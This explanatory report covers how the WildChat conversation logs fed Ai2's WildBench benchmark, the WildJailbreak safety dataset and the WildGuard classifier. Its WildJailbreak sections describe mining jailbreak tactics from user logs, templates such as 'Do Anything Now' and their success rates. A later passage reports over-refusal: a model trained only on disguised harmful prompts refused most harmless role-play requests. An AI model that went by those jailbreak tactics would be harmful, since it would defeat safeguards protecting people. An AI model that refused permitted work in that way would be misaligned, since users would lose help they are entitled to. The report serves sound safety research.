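# How WildChat conversations were used to build WildBench, WildJailbreak and WildGuard

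## What is WildChat, and what did it offer to other datasets?

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between ordinary internet users and OpenAI's chatbots, recorded from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they typed. Four of the six authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Researchers at Ai2 then drew on the collection to build a test of chatbots' abilities (WildBench), two safety datasets (WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix), and the training data for their own open models.

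WildChat is a collection of conversations between people and a language model. A prompt is what someone types to the model, and a turn is one prompt together with the model's reply. WildChat's prompts are in-the-wild, meaning that people typed them for their own purposes. Researchers need many prompts for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests using pairs of prompts and good replies, and for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In 2023, researchers outside the large companies had few real prompts because the companies did not share their logs. They used substitutes such as Dolly, a set of 15,011 prompts that experts wrote, or Alpaca, a set of 52,002 exchanges with synthetic prompts, which a language model writes on a researcher's instructions.

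### How the conversations were collected

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Both ran under the account of Yuntian Deng, then a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2. One sent messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, through OpenAI's paid API for developers. GPT-4 answered only about 24% of the conversations, partly because the team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

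Visitors didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement that listed research, service improvement and product development as possible uses of their data and allowed sharing with third parties. A second consent box then covered publication specifically: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared."

The service logged each turn separately, but every request included the full chat history so far, so the team rebuilt conversations by matching histories, with IP addresses and browser request headers as further evidence. They loosened the IP match where necessary because some people's addresses changed partway through a conversation. This grouped 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 of them for WildBench and released the other 1,039,785. Holding some back was sensible because a benchmark is much less useful once models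 have trained on its questions. The paper also gives a total of 1,009,245 in one place, but only 1,039,785 matches the subtraction.

Before releasing WildChat, the team used Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal details, and their own rules to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in at least ten languages. They looked up the country and state for each IP address, then replaced the address with a hash, a code that hides the address but is always the same for that address. Anyone can therefore still group the conversations that came from one address. The WildChat paper acknowledges this, and much of the later research on WildChat depends on this grouping.

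### What the conversations contain

User prompts in WildChat are long, averaging 296 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other public collection of a million real chats, and 20 in Alpaca. Prompt lengths vary enormously, so a minority of very long pasted texts must account for part of that average. About 41% of conversations have more than one turn. English makes up 53% of turns, Chinese 13% and Russian 12%, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M is 78% English.

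Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over the opening prompts of 1,000 English conversations to see what people wanted. It classified 61.9% of the prompts as "assisting or creative writing", followed by analysis and explanation at 13.6% and coding at 6.7%.

The WildChat paper also tested the dataset's breadth by training a copy of Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on the opening prompts of each of several datasets and measuring how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. On Open Assistant and ShareGPT, the WildChat copy did better than every copy except the one trained on the dataset being tested. It also came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. This is decent evidence that WildChat covers most of what the smaller datasets contain, although WildChat is also many times larger, and size alone would help.

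WildChat appealed to safety researchers because it contained more toxic material than other datasets. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of its user turns, against 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.01% in Alpaca. A model wrote Alpaca's prompts, and models evidently write almost no toxic prompts, at least unless someone asks for them. The true share in WildChat is probably above 6%. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of turns, and although the two tools agreed on only 3.73%, a manual check found that most of the disputed cases were toxic. Most of the flagged material is sexual, however. The moderation tool flagged 5.93% of turns as sexual, 0.79% as violent and 0.14% as hateful, so researchers studying other kinds of misuse have much less to work with than the overall rate suggests.

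The collection also holds jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model comply with a request it is trained to refuse. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of seven popular templates, many of them exact copies of texts circulating online. The best-known template, "Do Anything Now", drew a flagged reply 15.83% of the time, and one named "JailMommy" did so 71.16% of the time. Thousands of copies of a template are little more useful to a dataset builder than one copy, so the number of distinct tricks matters more than the number of attempts.

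### Whose conversations they are

WildChat's users are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users, and the WildChat paper does not claim they are. Hugging Face, which hosted the chatbots, attracts people who work in computing. Links posted on several Reddit forums brought in members of those forums. The chatbots also required no login, which appeals to people who want to stay anonymous.

Later researchers have suggested other reasons why people used WildChat's bots. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, suggest that some people used them for forbidden requests so that OpenAI would not ban their own addresses. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, point to low incomes and to living in countries without ChatGPT. The latter would fit the data, about a quarter of which comes from Russia and China.

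A few very heavy users make the skew worse. Gupta and colleagues had a model read the first three exchanges of 573,453 English conversations, and it marked 34% as requests for fiction. When they allowed each user only one conversation, the share fell to 7.1%. Among the people who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the conversations, and one of them revised a story over more than thirty conversations. (The 61.9% figure above is not directly comparable because it includes help with any kind of writing.) Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story-writing is the most common task in a random sample, but explanation overtakes it in a sample with one conversation per address. Anyone who builds on WildChat therefore has to decide whether to sample conversations or people, because the two methods give quite different datasets.

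*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between WildChat and a mainstream product, using the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among occasional users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. In their mix of tasks and subjects, WildChat's users as a whole look most like Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot is not a neutral baseline either, because it is attached to a search engine and gets many simple look-ups. Still, the gap is large, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that resources made from WildChat may not generalise to the average user.

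WildChat's site attracted people who push at a chatbot's limits. This skew is useful to researchers who want jailbreaks, but it is a defect for a benchmark that is supposed to reflect what real users ask.

### Personal information

The automatic cleaning missed a good deal of personal information. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector over English conversations from WildChat and found some in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates the problem, because most of the finds were names of people and organisations, and many of the people were invented for stories. The detector also mistook bits of code for web addresses. But the researchers did find a real passport number, access keys for online services, and contact details that belonged to real people. Almost 15% of queries touched on something sensitive, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a search for names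 and numbers would miss.

Consent does not solve the privacy problem, because it covers only the person who agreed. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool that Deng and other WildChat authors built for chat logs, includes an example. A search for personal details near the words "Visa Officer" led to a single hashed address. The other conversations from that address suggested that an employee of an immigration firm had pasted in sensitive information about clients, who never saw the consent screen.

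Even if the hashes were deleted, some of a person's conversations could still be linked to one another. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) converted conversations into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and matched each new one to its nearest earlier neighbour. For up to about 10% of WildChat users, they correctly linked at least one conversation to the same user's earlier ones, at a setting that wrongly matched 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on file. Each match is to a code rather than a name, but one message among the linked conversations could reveal the name.

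Gupta and colleagues report that WildChat's maintainers scrubbed further details after the *Trust No Bot* team alerted them, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the latest version leaves out some users who asked for removal. These removals do not affect existing copies, so a benchmark or training set that copied the text stays as it was until its own maintainers change it. To account for this, *The Garden of Forking Prompts* requires anyone who uses its data to fetch the conversations from the official WildChat release.

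### Later releases and the licence

The collection has since grown. A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026) still relies on it. The version most researchers use holds about 3.2 million conversations, rather than the 4.8 million in its name, because it excludes the toxic ones. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) counts 76 languages and 1.8 million users in it. Ai2's *Open data* page still describes only the original million conversations.

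The newer release differs from the earlier one in more than size. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later traffic, which they trace to many prompts built on identical templates for tasks such as translation. These prompts look like they came from software using a free service rather than from people chatting, and the researchers dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. The version without toxic conversations would also be a poor place to look for jailbreaks.

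WildChat's licence has also changed. Ai2 first released the dataset under its own ImpACT licences, whose permissions depend on how risky a dataset or model is. The million-conversation release now carries the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), according to *WildFeedback* (2024), and so does the 4.8M release. ODC-By lets people copy, adapt and redistribute a database, including commercially, as long as they give credit. Ai2 had already moved Dolma, its large corpus of training text, to ODC-By in April 2024, according to Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024). Derived datasets don't automatically carry the same licence. The WildBench team released its data under ImpACT, as a low-risk artifact, so reusers have to check each dataset separately.

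### Deng's part, and what each resource took

Yuntian Deng and Wenting Zhao are listed as equal contributors to WildChat, and Deng is the second author of the WildBench paper. He is not an author of the WildGuard paper or the paper on WildTeaming, the method behind WildJailbreak. The Vector Institute lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo and a visiting professor at NVIDIA. On his homepage, Deng says WildChat was also used outside Ai2, in the safety evaluation of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.

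The Ai2 resources differ in how much of users' own text they keep. *WildBench* (2024) keeps the most, since its tasks are users' conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) keeps the least, since researchers extracted jailbreak tactics from chat logs and had a model write new prompts around them. *WildGuard* (2024) is in between, with real chatbot conversations as one of four sources for its 86,759 training items. The instruction-tuning mixture for Tulu 3, an open model from Ai2, contains about 930,000 examples. *DynamixSFT* (2025) lists 100,000 of them as WildChat conversations with GPT-4 and 50,000 each as coming from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, so WildChat reached Tulu 3 both directly and through those two datasets.

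| Resource | Purpose | What it took from WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Benchmark for chatbots | Whole conversations, up to the user's last request |
| WildJailbreak | Safety training | Patterns only: jailbreak tactics, reused in synthetic prompts |
| WildGuardMix | Training and testing a safety classifier | Patterns, through synthetic prompts, and a small number of real prompts |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Instruction tuning | Whole conversations with GPT-4, and patterns through the two safety datasets |

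## How does WildBench turn users' conversations into a model ranking?

WildBench is a set of 1,024 requests that people typed into WildChat's chatbots. Each model being tested answers all of them, and a language model, called an LLM judge, grades the answers. The ranking orders models by their average grade. Bill Yuchen Lin, Yuntian Deng and colleagues released the first version in March 2024 and the current one that May, and describe the method in the paper *WildBench*.

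Earlier automatic tests of this kind covered a narrow range of tasks. More than half of AlpacaEval's 805 tasks are requests for information. Some are very easy ("What is the capital of Australia?"), and over 20 are requests for recipes. Arena-Hard's 500 tasks come from real users, as WildBench's do, but over 57% are about writing or fixing code. WildBench's requests are also longer, averaging 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval.

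### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

The team narrowed WildChat down in seven steps:

1. They dropped requests of fewer than 10 tokens or more than 3,000, along with conversations of more than five turns, which tend to wander between topics.
2. They dropped conversations that were toxic or not in English.
3. They turned each request into an embedding and discarded any whose similarity to another was above 0.9, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.
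4. They kept only the last conversation from each device.
5. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. The team dropped tasks that all three models rated "easy" or "very easy".
6. They took a random sample of 1,500 from what remained.
7. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4 Turbo's summary of each request, removed nonsensical tasks. This left 1,024.

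The last step removed 476 of the 1,500 tasks, nearly a third, and left 1,024. That is a round number in computing (2 to the power of 10), so the reviewers were probably aiming for it and may have removed some sensible tasks to reach it.

A finished task consists of the user's last request and up to four earlier exchanges. In one task, a user who has been asking for a spreadsheet formula complains that the chatbot has repeated the same one and asks for an alternative. The model under test has to answer that last request, even though a different model wrote the earlier replies.

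WildBench's filters cast doubt on its claim that the tasks mirror WildChat's own distribution and are therefore "natural". The language filter alone removes roughly half the material. Keeping one conversation per device also changes the mix of tasks, since a few heavy users account for most of the requests for fiction. This probably brings the tasks closer to what a typical visitor wanted, but it takes them further from WildChat as a whole. The difficulty filter then removes simple questions, which real users often ask.

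A random sample reproduces the mix of tasks left after filtering, which may differ from the original mix. The team says the task categories stayed in similar proportions to the original, but the supporting chart compares WildBench with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and doesn't show WildChat. WildBench's tasks fall into 12 categories, including role playing, data analysis and planning, and no category dominates as coding does in Arena-Hard. WildBench is best thought of as a varied set of hard English requests from WildChat's users.

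### The checklists

People can easily disagree about which of two essays is better, and an LLM judge's opinion is no more obviously right than theirs. To make the judging more consistent, WildBench gives every task its own checklist of 5 to 10 questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both contributed questions, so that the checklists wouldn't reflect only one model's preferences, and people reviewed the checklists.

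One user, for example, asked for an essay on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade and development, and on the role of young people. They wanted more than 1,200 words, "beautiful and poetic" language, plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist covers the essay's length, poetic language, data, discussion of young people and references to Indian history. It also covers whether the structure is clear and logical, which the user never mentioned.

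Some of these questions, such as those about word count, have factual answers. Others are matters of taste, but the judge at least has to consider each of the user's demands. The judge is told to use the checklist as a guide without being limited to it, and to write an analysis of the answer before giving a mark.

### The two scores

WB-Score grades each answer separately. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, gives it a mark from 1 to 10, where 5 or 6 means fair but flawed and 9 or 10 means perfect. The team treats 5 as the borderline of an acceptable answer, so they subtract 5 from each mark S and double the result:

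(S − 5) × 2

They then average the results over all the tasks. The formula can't give more than 10, but the published leaderboard has scores in the sixties, so the leaderboard appears to multiply the results by ten. A mean mark of 8.3 becomes 6.6 and appears as 66. The rescaling only widens the gaps between scores and never changes a model's rank, though the team says it helps to tell good models apart.

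WB-Reward compares two models' answers to the same request. The judge decides whether the tested model's answer is much better than a baseline model's (+1), slightly better (+0.5), equal (0), slightly worse (−0.5) or much worse (−1). Suppose that over ten tasks a model is much better four times, slightly better three times, equal twice and slightly worse once:

(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.50

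LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so WB-Reward has an optional length rule. If the winner of a *slight* win is longer than the loser by more than a set number of characters (the team prefers 500), the win becomes a tie. If one of the three slight wins above came from an answer that was 800 characters longer, it would become a tie worth 0 points, and the score would fall to 4.5 / 10 = 0.45. The rule doesn't affect clear wins. A slight loss to a much longer baseline answer also becomes a tie, which raises the score.

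The full WB-Reward averages a model's results against three baselines of different strengths: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. In June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked first with 35.7 out of a maximum of 100, the average of 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama. With a single baseline, its score would have depended heavily on which one was used.

WB-Score takes about ten minutes and $5 per model, and WB-Reward costs three to four times as much. Directly comparing every pair among 50 models would cost about $18,000, according to *WB ELO*, a note on a third score that the leaderboard later added. The third score instead uses the models' existing WB-Scores to decide which of two models wins each task. These simulated contests then update ratings taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Because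 the new score starts from the voters' ratings, its agreement with them is weak evidence about WildBench itself.

GPT-4 Turbo helped to rate the tasks and write the checklists. It also judges the answers and serves as a baseline, and it came second in the 2024 ranking. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so using GPT-4 Turbo as a judge could bias the ranking towards it. WildBench also tested Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and got very similar rankings, which is fairly reassuring.

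### Agreement with human voters

The team tested the scores by comparing them with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings (a system also used in chess) for hard English prompts in May 2024. They used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and Spearman correlation, which depends only on the models' order. Fourteen models had scores on all the tests, not including GPT-4o, which had no Arena-Hard score.

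| Score | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no length rule | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

The team emphasizes the correlations for the top six models, which are 0.98 for WB-Reward, 0.95 for WB-Score and 0.91 for Arena-Hard. They argue that agreement at the top matters most because new models will compete with the best ones. That's reasonable, but six models are very few. Llama-3-8B took sixth place with a rating of 1144, one point ahead of Qwen1.5-72B. Replacing Llama with Qwen lowers the correlations, calculated from the published scores, to 0.90 for WB-Reward, 0.91 for WB-Score and 0.86 for Arena-Hard, which still leaves WildBench ahead.

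WB-Reward leads in every column of the table, which is decent evidence that it works. WB-Score has no clear lead. Across all 14 models, it trails AlpacaEval on Pearson correlation and Arena-Hard on rank correlation. High correlations are also easier to get here because the models vary so widely in ability, from GPT-4 Turbo down to the tiny Gemma-2B. Even the average length of a model's answers has a correlation of 0.55 with the human ratings.

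The same kind of comparison is the main evidence for the checklists. WB-Score's correlation across all models was 0.905 without them and 0.925 with them. But the main results list 0.940 for what should be the same score, with no explanation. The checklists may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much, because that discrepancy is nearly as large as the improvement. The length rule makes even less difference. Setting it at 500 characters raises WB-Reward's correlation across all 14 models from 0.973 to 0.976.

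The choice of tasks can affect how a benchmark ranks models. On AlpacaEval, a tuned version of Llama-3-8B has a length-controlled score of 44.7, compared with 34.4 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. On WildBench, the larger model leads with a WB-Score of 60.4 to 53.9. The small model does about as well as the large one on information-seeking and creative tasks, and AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests for information. The tuned model had no Chatbot Arena rating, so the two rankings can't be checked against human votes, but WildBench's is more believable for general use.

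All of this takes Chatbot Arena as the standard, but Chatbot Arena has its own problems. In *WildBench* (2024), Deng and his co-authors complained that it was costly and slow, lacked data transparency, and made it difficult to judge all models on the same data. Wenting Zhao, who led WildChat with Deng, later examined the votes with Rush and Goyal. Their paper, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that such a ranking becomes unreliable when only 10% of the votes are bad ones cast by careless or malicious visitors.

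Companies can also influence Chatbot Arena's ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies tested many private variants on the site and could withhold the weaker results, and that one tested 27 before a release. LMArena, which runs the site, disputes parts of this work in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says, for instance, that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than 8.8%. A high correlation with the May 2024 ratings is evidence of agreement with a particular group of voters, whose judgement may be wrong, though none of this shows that those ratings were wrong.

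### Leakage

The WildBench team uses conversations held back from WildChat's public release so that the test questions stay out of models' training data. Slides for *WildBench* from a 2025 conference still list this as the safeguard. Holding the conversations back stops a developer who trains on WildChat from including the test by accident.

However, most of WildBench's tasks, and perhaps all of them, are on the open web, where anyone collecting training text could pick them up. The WildBench team put a "public subset" on Hugging Face. Stanford's HELM project, which runs WildBench on many models, publishes the prompts it uses, and an undated *WildBench* entry in a Stanford lab's database lists all 1,024 items, with models' responses to individual tasks. The team planned regular updates with new conversations, which would have reduced this risk, but the benchmark still uses the 2024 tasks.

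Holding test conversations back from the public release can't remove a subtler advantage of training on WildChat. The public conversations come from the same chatbots and the same kinds of user as the test. WildBench keeps only the last conversation from each device, and nothing in the published procedure prevents earlier ones from the same device from appearing in the public release. A model trained on WildChat, as Ai2's Tulu 3 was, has probably been trained on requests much like the test's. No experiment has measured how much this helps. It isn't cheating, since training on real requests should make a model better at them, but it could make the model look better than it is compared with one trained on other data.

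### Use since 2024

In March 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a leaderboard that began with 22 models and five tests. WildBench was one of the five, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, a copy of the HELM software's release notes. One criterion for choosing the tests was whether they had reached saturation, the point where scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have kept the software running since June 2026, but they add no new results to its leaderboards.

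This makes it hard to tell whether WildBench still distinguishes today's leading models. The Stanford database entry, which covers 71 models, marks it as unsaturated, but the entry is undated, so that means little. Ai2's *WildBench* collection on Hugging Face lists the original leaderboard as running. Few developers seem to publish scores any more. AnotherWrapper's *Wild Bench*, a price-comparison page updated in August 2026, has them for only 8 of its 282 models. Two models from the French company Mistral, its large model and a 14-billion-parameter one, tie for first place there at 68.5. The page is weak evidence, but the tie is what one would expect if WildBench were close to saturated.

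In the 2024 results, the WB-Scores of GPT-4o, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were already close together, between 63.1 and 65.3. That spread is about a tenth of a point on the judge's ten-point scale. WB-Reward separated the same models much better, with scores from 20.1 to 35.7.

Newer work supports this. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), an LLM judge graded summaries out of ten, and its scores for avoiding invented facts ranged only from 9.95 to 10.00 across three models and ten languages. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways to predict how models will do on harder tasks once their scores on an easier benchmark have converged. Having an LLM judge compare answers in pairs worked best, with about a fifth of the prediction error of a method that used benchmark accuracy.

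WildBench's pairwise score is therefore more likely to remain useful than its individual scores, but it would need new baselines. GPT-4o already beat Llama-2-70B comfortably in 2024. The leading models of 2026 would presumably win almost every comparison with Llama-2-70B or Claude 3 Haiku, so only comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo might still show differences between them.

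## How much of WildJailbreak and WildGuard comes from real users?

Ai2's two safety resources, WildJailbreak and WildGuard, contain very little text written by real users, unlike WildBench, which uses people's conversations as they typed them. Language models wrote all of WildJailbreak's roughly 262,000 prompts and replies, and users supplied only the tricks for getting round a chatbot's safety training. WildGuard is a classifier, a model that labels prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. Chatbot users wrote 1,888 (2.2%) of its 86,759 training items.

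### Extracting the tricks

A jailbreak usually combines a request with a disguise. WildTeaming, the method behind WildJailbreak, separates the two and keeps the disguise. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes five steps:

1. The team took single-turn conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged either the prompt or the reply.
2. They gave the prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful reply. This left 8,981 prompts from WildChat and 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M.
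3. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tricks, which the paper calls tactics.
4. GPT-4 went through all the prompts. It restated each underlying request in plain words, listed the tactics and defined any new ones.
5. The team used embeddings to group tactics with similar definitions.

GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics, 62,218 of them in WildChat's prompts. Grouping all of these uses produced 5,688 clusters, which cover tricks of style, formatting, genre and context. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone produced 2,526 clusters, so adding WildChat more than doubled the number.

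In the paper, the team argues that chat logs are a richer source of tactics than existing datasets. The average WildChat prompt in this sample has 6.9 tactics, compared with 1.8 in HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset that paid annotators wrote. That supports the argument, although the team had already selected the chat prompts for being hard to refuse. The cluster totals are less informative because the team examined 16,854 chat prompts and only 500 from HH-RLHF. A collection of just 666 human-written jailbreak templates produced 510 clusters.

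### The four parts of WildJailbreak

A vanilla prompt makes its request directly, while an adversarial prompt disguises it the way a jailbreak does. Either kind can be harmful or benign, so the dataset has four parts.

| Part | Items | Who wrote the prompts | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, covering 13 categories of risk | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | GPT-4, imitating the wording or subjects of harmful requests | Helpful answer by GPT-3.5 |
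| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, rewriting vanilla harmful prompts | Refusal copied from the vanilla version |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral, rewriting vanilla benign prompts | Helpful answer by GPT-3.5 |

To make an adversarial prompt, the team picked two to seven tactics at random and had a model rewrite a vanilla prompt with them. For the harmful part, they picked only from the 500 most common clusters, less than a tenth of the list. The harmful part therefore left out rare tactics, which researchers would be least likely to think of themselves.

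Users' messages also had a small indirect role, because the team used WildChat requests to help train a filter for removing rewritten prompts that had lost their harmful intent. The filter agreed with human labels on 81% of adversarial prompts, so some of WildJailbreak's prompts are probably in the wrong part of the dataset.

The paper acknowledges that its prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries" and may have the style of the models that wrote them. The team removed some of the prompts with stock openings, but the phrase "you are a" still occurs 15,371 times in the adversarial harmful part.

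### What training on WildJailbreak achieves

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to harmful prompts by its attack success rate, the percentage of those prompts that get the model to produce the requested content. A lower rate means the model is more resistant.

The team trained one copy of Llama-2 7B on about 300,000 general examples, and others on the same examples plus items from WildJailbreak. The main version added 200,000 items, 50,000 from each of WildJailbreak's four parts. They tested the copies on three sets of harmful prompts. HarmBench contains direct requests, DAN puts HarmBench requests into human-written jailbreak templates, and WildJailbreak's own test set uses WildTeaming. They also tested for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

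| Training data | HarmBench attack success | DAN attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | Refusal of benign adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plus all four parts | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plus vanilla parts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plus adversarial parts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Plus harmful parts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

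The fall on HarmBench from 59.1% to 3.1% is large, but the starting rate is artificially high because the team had removed refusals from the general examples. They did this because some of those responses refused and then complied anyway. A model trained on the original mixture, which included refusals, scored 20.8%. These figures cover only HarmBench's "standard" requests. Across the whole benchmark, which includes requests for copyrighted text, the rate fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

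Users' tactics don't explain the HarmBench result, since training on the vanilla parts alone did slightly better than training on all four parts. DAN provides much better evidence for the tactics. People wrote its templates, and adding the adversarial parts to the vanilla ones cut attack success from 43.7% to 14.0%. The even larger fall on WildJailbreak's own test is less convincing because that test draws on the same 500 clusters as the training data.

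The benign parts prevent over-refusal. The copy trained only on harmful items refused 54.4% of benign adversarial prompts (136 of 250), compared with 1.6% (4 of 250) for the copy trained on all four parts. The adversarial harmful items caused the difference. A copy trained only on those refused 54.8%, while one trained only on vanilla harmful items refused 2.0%. The model had apparently learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. That would be a serious fault in a chatbot, because many people write elaborate role-play for innocent reasons.

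The training had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, rose from 49.5 to 49.7, and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. With half as many general examples, just 2,000 WildJailbreak items reduced attack success on HarmBench from 69.2% to 6.9%. Defending against jailbreaks took more data. The same 2,000 items reduced the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 74.7% to 33.7%, and 40,000 items reduced it to 12.3%.

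None of these training experiments compares users' tactics with invented ones. The appendix tests changes to the number of tactics per prompt and the strictness of the filters, but not to the source of the tactics. A straightforward test would be to have GPT-4 invent 500 tactics and keep the rest of the method the same. Until someone does this, WildJailbreak's success on DAN could be due to users' ingenuity or simply to a large, varied supply of disguised requests.

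In an experiment reported in the appendix, the team trained another copy of the model on the collection of human-written jailbreaks that supplies DAN's templates. This copy did worse on DAN than the one trained on WildJailbreak's synthetic prompts, with an attack success rate of 27.3% compared with 14.0%, even though it had trained on the same kind of jailbreak as the test. This is weak evidence in favour of synthetic prompts, because the two datasets also differ in size, requests and replies.

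### WildGuard's tasks and training data

WildGuard takes a prompt and, if there is one, the chatbot's reply. It classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless reply isn't always a refusal. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes them.

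Ai2 made WildGuard by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the training part of WildGuardMix. The counts in the *WildGuard* paper add up as follows:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial prompts, made with WildTeaming | 40,356 | 46.5% |
| Synthetic vanilla prompts | 31,523 | 36.3% |
| Prompts by annotators, from older safety datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Extra examples to cover replies that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4.0% |
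| In-the-wild prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,888 | 2.2% |

Nearly half of the items therefore use tactics from real users. Half of the in-the-wild prompts are labeled harmful and half benign. The paper doesn't report how many came from WildChat.

### What the real prompts add

The ablations in the WildGuard paper use the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

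F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts, and a classifier flags 80 prompts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60, so its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the paper's 100-point scale. A classifier needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1.

The team retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one data source each time. The table shows how well each version spotted harmful prompts. WildGuardTest is the test part of WildGuardMix, and ToxicChat is a public test made of real users' prompts. The last column averages the scores on the paper's other four public tests.

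| Training data | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Without in-the-wild prompts | 60.5 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Without synthetic adversarial prompts | 71.1 | 84.4 | 88.0 |
| Without synthetic vanilla prompts | 75.3 | 89.8 | 85.7 |
| Without annotators' prompts | 71.5 | 86.8 | 86.6 |

Removing the 1,888 real prompts from WildGuard's training data lowers its ToxicChat score by 10.3 points and barely changes its scores on the other benchmarks. The drop is too large to dismiss as chance, because ToxicChat scores ranged only from 70.8 to 73.8 when the team trained WildGuard from six different base models. WildGuardTest was unlikely to show the benefit of real prompts, because all its own prompts are synthetic.

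However, ToxicChat isn't an independent sample of real users. Its queries came from an open-source chatbot (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *ToxicChat*), which the WildGuard paper identifies as the online demo of Vicuna, hosted by LMSYS. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). Some of WildGuard's training prompts therefore probably came from the same website as the test prompts, and a few could be the same messages.

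The ablation is good evidence that training on prompts from a service helps a classifier on that service, but much weaker evidence that real prompts help in general. It also doesn't isolate WildChat's contribution. Retraining with only the WildChat prompts would show whether prompts from one service help a classifier on another.

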